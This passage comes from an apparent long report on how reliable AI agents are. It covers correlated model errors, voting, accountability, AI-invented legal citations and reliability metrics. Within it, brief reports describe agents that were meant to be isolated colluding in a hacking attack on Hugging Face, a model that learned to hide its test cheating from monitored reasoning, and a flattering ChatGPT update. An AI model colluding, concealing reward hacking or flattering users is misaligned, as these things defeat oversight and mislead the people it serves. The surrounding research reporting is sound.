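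The other obstacle was cost, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But 27 programs by one model may have more in common than 27 programs by different students.

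### Why more guards can mean less security

People can also become less reliable because they know others are there. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this could make the plants less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

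At a guarded plant, the worrying source of common-cause error, also called common-mode error, is the guards themselves, because one of them may be working for the enemy. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 200 has an 18% chance. If a single traitor can let attackers in, each new guard adds a way for the plant to fail. Extra guards can also lead to shirking, where guards pay less attention because they expect someone else to notice an intruder, and to overcompensation, where managers feel so safe that they take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

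Redundancy can create three risks in an office. A second reviewer of a contract is another person who could leak it. The first reviewer may read less carefully if she knows someone else will read it after her, as nurses may do when a colleague is going to check the dose. And a manager who has three agents checking a fourth may trust the checks enough to give the fourth access to the company's bank account.

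There is little evidence on how often these mechanisms outweigh the benefit of extra staff. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing security force and found support for two of the three, including common-mode error, but the results of a simulation depend on what its designer assumes about guards. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn adds other ways a larger force could backfire, such as weakening each guard's sense of being a valued member of the team. He cites interviews suggesting that such effects occurred at some American plants after 2001. But he also points out, as Sagan acknowledges, that these arguments show only that the size of the force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

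AI agents don't get bored or resent extra colleagues, so some of the reasons people shirk may not apply to them. They can still make common-cause errors, because a firm can run a thousand copies of a single model, all with the same flaws.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

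Agreement of this kind matters because it can prevent a vote from exposing errors. Suppose three models each err on 10% of questions, independently of one another. Exactly two are wrong on 2.7% of questions. If those two give the same wrong answer a third of the time, the vote selects it on 0.9% of questions and splits three ways on the other 1.8%, which a firm can send to a person. If they agree 60% of the time, the vote selects a wrong answer on 1.6% of questions and splits on only 1.1%. Real models probably also tend to err on the same questions, which would make the vote even less reliable.

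Using models from different companies helped only a little. After allowing for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

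Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Theirs is

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is how often the two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every option, and *c*_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

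Both papers also examined models that grade other models. A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it accepts any wrong answer it would have given. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Across nine graders, models more similar to the grader received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a grader from another company is therefore not enough to make its judgments independent.

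These numbers are provisional, partly because all of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Exam writers often choose wrong options that match typical mistakes, so some of the agreement comes from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, which could explain part of why better models appear more similar. Goel and colleagues also note that they had to use multiple-choice questions because the similarity of free text is still difficult to measure. Agents that write reports have many more ways to be wrong, so their errors may coincide less often.

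Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring for the same job at multiple firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a set, about 20% had none. Some of this is appropriate, because every firm should reject a weak candidate. But when one model underrates a strong candidate, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

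### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports the most striking success of voting among AI agents. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent, which received the current position and a known strategy and supplied only the next move.

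For each move, the system asked the model repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *q*, independently each time, and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the right answer wins with probability

*q*ᵏ / [*q*ᵏ + (1 − *q*)ᵏ]

Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of attempts. A single agent has no realistic chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, and the system has a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. With *k* = 4, the chance is 99%. Because each additional vote reduces errors so steeply, *k* only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

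The experiment used *k* = 3 and reached the end with no errors. Most moves needed only the first three rounds of votes. The number of undecided moves then fell exponentially, so later rounds added very few calls to the model. The total was a little over three million calls, about three times as many as asking once per move. The method also succeeded with a simpler rule, under which the first answer to receive three votes won.

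A few moves took many more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggests that the model's errors on them were correlated. Getting even one of these moves wrong ruins the whole solution. If the model is wrong 60% of the time on a particular move, the wrong answer reaches a lead of three first in 77% of runs, and requiring a larger lead makes this more likely. The researchers reduced the problem by "red-flagging", or discarding answers that are too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that these are signs of confused reasoning.

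The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Each move has one right answer, and a program can easily check whether two answers match. People had also given the agents the strategy, so the agents didn't have to plan, and had divided the work into tiny steps that require almost no context. A legal brief has none of these features. Two good briefs can differ in every paragraph, so the firm needs someone to judge whether they agree. This judge acts as the vote-counter, whose reliability again limits the system's. Voting may still help with office tasks that resemble the puzzle, such as reading the total from an invoice or assigning a payment to an account.

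### How errors spread among agents

Most teams of agents divide a job among themselves and pass on their results rather than voting, so one agent's error can become another's starting point. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget for each. In an "independent" team, the agents work separately and the system combines their results. A "centralised" team has a coordinator that assigns the work and checks the results. In a "decentralised" team, the agents talk directly to one another, and a "hybrid" team has both a coordinator and direct communication between agents.

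An earlier version of the paper, with 180 configurations, estimated how much each arrangement amplified errors compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These factors can't be ratios of task failure rates, because an independent team's failure rate would then exceed 100% whenever a single agent failed on more than 6% of tasks. The ranking is more useful than the exact figures. Errors spread most when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, while a coordinator stopped some errors from spreading. Working separately didn't help unless a later step used the agents' disagreements to correct errors.

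Even the best arrangement was worse than a single agent on some work. In the same version, a centralised team did about 80% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which agents can split up and do in parallel. On a planning task in which every step depended on the one before, all the teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Better models also raised average performance under all five arrangements, so a firm may gain more from a better agent than from additional ones.

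AI agents that are meant to be separate can also start working together without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many exchanged messages and joined in the attack, so running many agents did not provide an independent check on any of them.

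### Readers with different weaknesses

If copies of a model share too many errors, it may be better to pair the model with a different kind of reader, such as a person. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray, because either may miss a cancer. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to double reading or to a system in which AI replaced much of the second reading. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

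The system with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4% of women. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of which the earlier screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that an increase of more than about 18% is unlikely.

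A plausible explanation is that the software and the radiologists have different weaknesses. Two radiologists have similar training and look for similar signs, so the second will miss some cancers the first missed. Software trained on a huge number of images may pick up patterns that neither would notice, while a radiologist can recognise an old scar that confuses the software.

MASAI didn't test this explanation directly. The software may have helped by directing the radiologists' attention to the riskiest examinations, whether or not its errors differed from theirs. The radiologists also saw its marks and scores, so their judgements were not independent of it. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists less accurate. A hospital could measure how well the software and radiologists complement each other by having them read the same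 images separately and counting the cancers that both missed. An employer could similarly count the errors that two AI agents share before paying for the second.

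## Accountability: who answers for a mistake

Even a careful employer will sometimes release a mistake. Accountability means that a particular person or organisation must explain the mistake and bear the consequences. It gives people a reason to do reviews and tests properly and settles what happens when these fail, but it doesn't catch errors itself.

### Five jobs under one name

Suppose a pharmacist dispenses ten times the prescribed dose and injures a patient. The risk of losing her licence gave her a reason to read the label carefully. If she has made the same mistake repeatedly, the regulator can stop her from practising. The hospital can use her initials on the record to find where the error began. The hospital or its insurer pays the patient. An inquiry may lead the hospital to store the two strengths of the drug on different shelves.

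Accountability deters carelessness, removes people who keep failing, traces errors to their source, compensates victims and makes the organisation learn. An arrangement can do one of these things without the others. New Zealand's public scheme pays patients for injuries from treatment without requiring them to prove fault, so it compensates victims but does little to deter carelessness. A firm that sacks a clerk for misreading a form deters the other clerks from being careless, but if the form is confusing, the next clerk will misread it too.

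In the formula *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*, deterrence and removal lower *p*, the share of tasks on which workers err. Learning can lower *p* or raise *d*, the share of errors caught. Compensation doesn't directly change any of the three, but making the firm pay for its failures gives it a reason to improve them all.

### Punishment and the reporting of errors

Deterrence can hinder learning, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how far their clearance allowed them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

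In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares what it has learned. If the FAA hears of a violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years can't use it. The system therefore keeps the threat of punishment for recklessness but mostly removes it for honest slips, which the threat does little to prevent because a pilot doesn't know she is making one.

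Voluntary reports are a good way to learn what causes errors but a poor measure of how often they happen. Amy Edmondson, a researcher who worked on the Boston drug-error project, found in 1996 that hospital units with more supportive nurse managers had *higher* rates of detected errors. She attributed this to nurses in these units being more willing to talk about mistakes. A hospital that rewarded the units with the fewest reports would have rewarded those where nurses were less willing to do so.

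### What changes when the worker is an agent

An AI agent has no wages or licence to lose, so the prospect of a penalty can't make it careful as it does a pharmacist. Training has a similar effect in advance, because developers reward good results and penalise bad ones. But after an agent makes a mistake, it will usually be just as likely to repeat it unless someone notices and changes its instructions, tools or training.

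A firm can withdraw an AI agent in minutes, without notice or severance pay. However, a thousand copies of one model all have the same flaws. Withdrawing one copy leaves the same flaws in the rest, and withdrawing them all stops the work of a thousand agents at once.

An agent's errors can be easier to trace than a person's, because the harness can record every file the agent opened and every command it ran. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, list what an investigator needs: logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, numbered versions of the agent's rules, a record of changes to its memory, a way for people to override it, and a clear division of responsibility between people. They also distinguish explanations that an investigator can test from stories that only rationalise the result, and an agent's own account of why it deleted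 a file may well be such a story.

Agents have their clearest advantage over people in learning from mistakes. A hospital that changes its rules after an overdose has to teach hundreds of nurses, some of whom will forget, whereas a correction to a model reaches every copy. But a bad update also reaches every copy. In April 2025, OpenAI released one that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Firms that rent a model also depend on its developer for much of the learning, since they can usually change the agent's instructions and tools but not the model itself.

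Punishment can also conflict with reporting when AI models are trained. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When they penalised the model for writing this, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer who penalises every admission of error may likewise end up with an agent that makes just as many errors but leaves them out of its logs.

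An agent cannot compensate anyone for a mistake, because it owns nothing. Someone with money to lose and the power to change how the work is done has to answer for the mistake, which in practice means a person or a firm. If that required a named employee to read and approve everything an agent produced, her reading speed would limit the whole operation. The later discussion of what slows adoption covers this problem.

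A firm can answer for work that no individual has approved. A lift manufacturer, for example, is liable for a defect even though nobody signs off each journey. Liability and insurance can therefore push a firm to be reliable, whatever mix of people and software does the checking. From 1866, when boilers often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in the United States inspected the boilers it insured, so owners who wanted cover had to meet its engineers' standards.

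### What the law makes firms pay for

The best-known ruling on an automated agent's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website said he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

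The decision doesn't bind other courts, and such a small sum would not make an airline change much. A check on a chatbot's answers pays for the firm only if

*c* < *e* × *d* × *q* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of checking one answer, *e* the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, *L* the customer's loss from a wrong answer, and *q* the chance that the firm has to make it good. Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, the check catches 70% of those, and each costs a customer C$650. Checking then saves customers about C$9 per answer. If only one misled customer in 50 obtains compensation, it saves the airline 18 cents. A check that cost a dollar would be well worth having, but the airline would have no financial reason to buy it, apart from legal costs and bad publicity. Liability can drive reliability only as far as victims notice their losses and claim them.

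Lawmakers have since made some claims easier. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else contributed to it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from December 2026. An injured consumer has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as Moffatt's. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a companion proposal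 that would have helped people bring claims based on fault.

Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, these systems will have to record events automatically to help trace mistakes. The organisations that use them will have to keep the logs for at least six months.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Firms whose insurers use them have to bear the resulting losses themselves or buy separate cover, which several specialists sell. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers a policy that pays if a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, so it would not cover an ordinary mistake by a model that performs as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents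 with a technical standard and audits against it, much as the boiler insurer combined cover with inspection.

It is too early to tell whether insured agents err less. Common-cause error also gives insurers a particular reason to be wary of AI. A fire in one office rarely coincides with a fire in another, but a fault in a popular model can affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a large loss at one company, but not a single mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

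### The moral crumple zone

A firm can also satisfy the demand for accountability by putting an employee next to the machine and blaming her when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest the technological system absorbs the blame and so protects the system, despite having had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

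A later case shows how hard it can be to divide blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The employee at the wheel, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also found that the software hadn't correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian, and that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

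She was partly to blame, but punishing her did not fix the software or the supervision. Crumple zones matter for reliability as well as fairness because a firm learns less, and has less reason to change, when the blame stops at the operator. An employee who approves hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day, with a few seconds for each, is in much the same position. She can usefully answer for them only if she has the time and knowledge to spot a bad action and the authority to stop it.

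Courts sometimes take such differences into account. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with citations that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the third, the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

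### Invented citations in court filings

Most lawyers have far more control over a brief than a test driver has over a car's software. They sign their filings, can look up every cited case first, and risk a fine or their career if they don't. If accountability were enough to stop errors from reaching the outside world, invented citations should be rare.

Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on material invented by AI. In its best-known entry, *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), a passenger's lawyers cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the court questioned them, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name they had falsely used.

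The case made headlines around the world, so later offenders had plenty of warning. The latest count, on 23 November 2026, was 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers and most of the others involve people representing themselves.

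A Louisiana lawyer knew that his draft contained invented quotations because a clerk had found some. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to the Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

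Removal can be too slow to prevent repeated mistakes. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family lawyer whom courts criticised four times within 30 days.

Penalties can also fall on someone who didn't make the mistake. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After further false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. The lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

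Training also does not guarantee that an organisation learns. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who filed invented quotations chaired its AI subcommittee. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court made him pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm.

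### What the count can and cannot show

These cases show that signatures and sanctions don't eliminate even an error that is easy to detect. Accountability may still prevent many such errors, but nobody knows how many lawyers checked their citations for fear of a sanction. To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many filings were written with AI and how many of those someone checked.

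The first number is very uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. The same researchers found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If AI use is that common, the cases could be a small share of the filings even if there were several times as many as are known. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

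The count of errors is incomplete too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts and opponents miss many invented citations, that judges don't mention every one they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the databases researchers search.

Comparing groups doesn't solve the problem. Lawyers account for over a third of the cases, but they probably write well over a third of the filings in the courts that the database covers best. If so, they err less per filing than people representing themselves. Fear of losing a licence could explain this, but so could legal training and access to research databases. Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. A lawyer practising alone has no colleague to review her work, which fits the case for scaffolding.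 But small firms are also very common, and Pfefferkorn had no figure for their share of filings.

The number of cases fell during 2026, which looks encouraging, but some of the fall is probably due to a delay in recording. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May. If the second quarter's decisions were evenly spread, the later figures imply that about 1,630 of the cases now in the database had been decided by that date, so roughly 175 had not yet been recorded. The figures for recent quarters will therefore probably rise, though perhaps not enough to cancel the fall.

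Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. If so, it is weak evidence that sanctions work. The evidence that models have improved is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models by having them write legal documents from 92 prompts. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% for the earliest models to 1.23% for a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. But UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a Nature report on an analysis of models released up to late 2026, which found that new models almost never invent academic sources. That analysis had not been peer reviewed, and academic references may be easier for models to get right than legal ones.

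Small error rates also explain why the habit of not checking survives. Suppose a lawyer files briefs with 20 citations each, and each citation has a 1.23% chance of being invented. If errors are independent, 22% of her unchecked briefs contain at least one invented citation. At a rate of 0.1%, only 2% do. She could then file dozens of unchecked briefs without trouble and conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time.

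Science is a useful comparison with law because researchers can count all the references. Scientists, like lawyers, put their names to their work, but they seldom have to answer to a judge for mistakes. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. Only 4,046 were invented, or about one in 24,000, but the number per 10,000 papers rose from about four in 2023 to 57 in early 2026, so the increase is not just the result of more papers being published. Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates a far higher total, 146,932 in 2025 alone, from a collection that also includes papers that haven't been peer reviewed. There is no comparable rate for courts, so it is impossible to tell whether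 sanctions have made lawyers more careful than scientists.

Courts are tightening lawyers' duty to check citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new Florida rule under which lawyers must verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Lawyers already had that duty, so requiring them to affirm it may change little. A court could instead check the citations itself. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, has a tool that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million real ones and flags any it can't find. A court that rejected filings with flagged citations would stop most wholly invented cases, even when the lawyer hadn't checked them.

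Automatic checks are much weaker on subtler errors. Liu and colleagues planted several kinds of mistake in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system, GPT-5 with search tools, found 84% overall but only 53% of the wrong page references. Judging by its combined score for detection and precision, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Hicks adds that AI-written briefs sometimes concede points unnecessarily or drop strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch these mistakes. A judge may never learn of them, so they may go unpunished.

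## What checks need from the people and agents inside them

A pharmacist who queries a doctor's order does more than follow the rule that she must read it. She knows which drugs doctors tend to confuse, and the doctor may have told her he was unsure of the dose. She may also notice something no procedure mentions, such as a patient who already seems drowsy at the counter. She and the doctor will probably both remember the incident.

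This suggests a serious objection to the third and fourth premises. Reviews and procedures may work only because the people in them make errors in predictable places, know when they are unsure, notice problems the rules don't cover and learn from failures. If AI agents do these things badly, the same checks will catch a smaller share of their errors than of employees' errors.

### Where AI models go wrong

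*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that societies have built their checks around the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people err more when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments to avoid leaving one inside the patient. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, their errors cluster, and someone who can't do calculus will usually say so. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models err at seemingly random points, so a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. Models also sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

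If an AI model's errors are spread evenly across easy and difficult work, reviewers can no longer catch most of them by checking only the difficult parts. Suppose a report has ten difficult passages and 90 easy ones, and 80% of a junior analyst's errors are in the difficult ones. A manager who reads only those ten passages sees 80% of the analyst's errors. If a model wrote the report and its errors were spread evenly, she would see 10% of them.

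Research on newer models contradicts part of this description. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people with models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The study used 160 problems about finding the most likely explanation. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters got wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a problem about cause and effect misled people and models in similar ways. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models' errors fall into much the same categories as people's, although order affected the models less strongly and less consistently.

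The problems that models and people find hard overlap only partly. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, found that even the models that best matched people's sense of difficulty had systematic failures of their own. The models also seemed more similar to one another than to people in which puzzles they found hard. All of these studies use short problems, so they provide little evidence about where an agent will make mistakes during a day's work on a company's accounts.

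Schneier and Sanders's point about confidence has held up better. *The Shared Word* (2026) examines how models and people fail on Dutch word puzzles. Wrong answers from good models and the best human solver usually fitted one or two of the clues. But the human left 47 puzzles blank for lack of a good enough answer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left seven blank. The models' blanks mostly came from repeating the same candidates until they reached their output length limit. One person is a small sample, but the difference matters to reviewers, who can see that a blank needs attention but may miss a plausible wrong answer.

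Human-like errors can also be harder for a reviewer to catch. Anyone can spot the mistake in a claim that cabbages eat goats. When a model fails where people fail, the reviewer knows which passages to read but is more likely to make the same mistake herself, a common-cause error shared by a person and a machine. On the reasoning problems that defeated most of the models, people did roughly as well as chance.

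By January 2026, Schneier and Sanders had changed their emphasis. In *AI & Humans*, they still call some AI mistakes bizarre but also argue that agents respond to ordinary good management, such as clear objectives and firm boundaries.

### Reliability in four parts

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton study of the capability-reliability gap mentioned at the start, is the most detailed measurement of how dependably agents behave. It uses four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated, robustness is how well it copes with changed conditions, and predictability is how well it forecasts its own failures. Safety, which the paper defines more narrowly than Leveson does, is how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm this could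 do.

They use twelve measures in all. The main ones are:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
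| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | 1 minus (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations) |

An agent that always succeeds at 60% of its tasks and always fails at the rest has a consistency score of 1. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task has the same accuracy but scores only 0.04 for consistency. A firm can give the first agent the tasks it does well and keep the others for its staff, but it can't divide the work this way with the second.

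Calibration and discrimination are also easy to confuse. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

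The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculation and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made some tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

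Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency did not improve much. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning made several agents less accurate on GAIA.

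Some of the improvement in calibration may come from better accuracy. An agent that always claims 90% confidence becomes perfectly calibrated if its success rate rises from 40% to 90%, even if it has learned nothing about its own limits.

The study's main limitation is that it ran each benchmark with only one harness, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results. A commercial product that reruns failed steps or tests its own output might be much more consistent. The airline results also rest on only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Removing those made the agents look more predictable, since an agent that is right but marked wrong appears overconfident. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are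 in normal use.

How much an agent's remaining unreliability matters depends on what the agent is for. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant, when a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it acts alone. This assumes that the person will reliably catch the failures, which the evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt.

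In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that when agents act alone in high-stakes work, how they fail will matter until they reach 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the last.

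### Whether agents know when they have failed

Discrimination, the ability to tell correct work from incorrect work, matters most to a firm that can't check everything, and coding agents have done badly at it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 demanding software problems. After each attempt, another agent running on the same model read the patch and estimated the chance that it worked.

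| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
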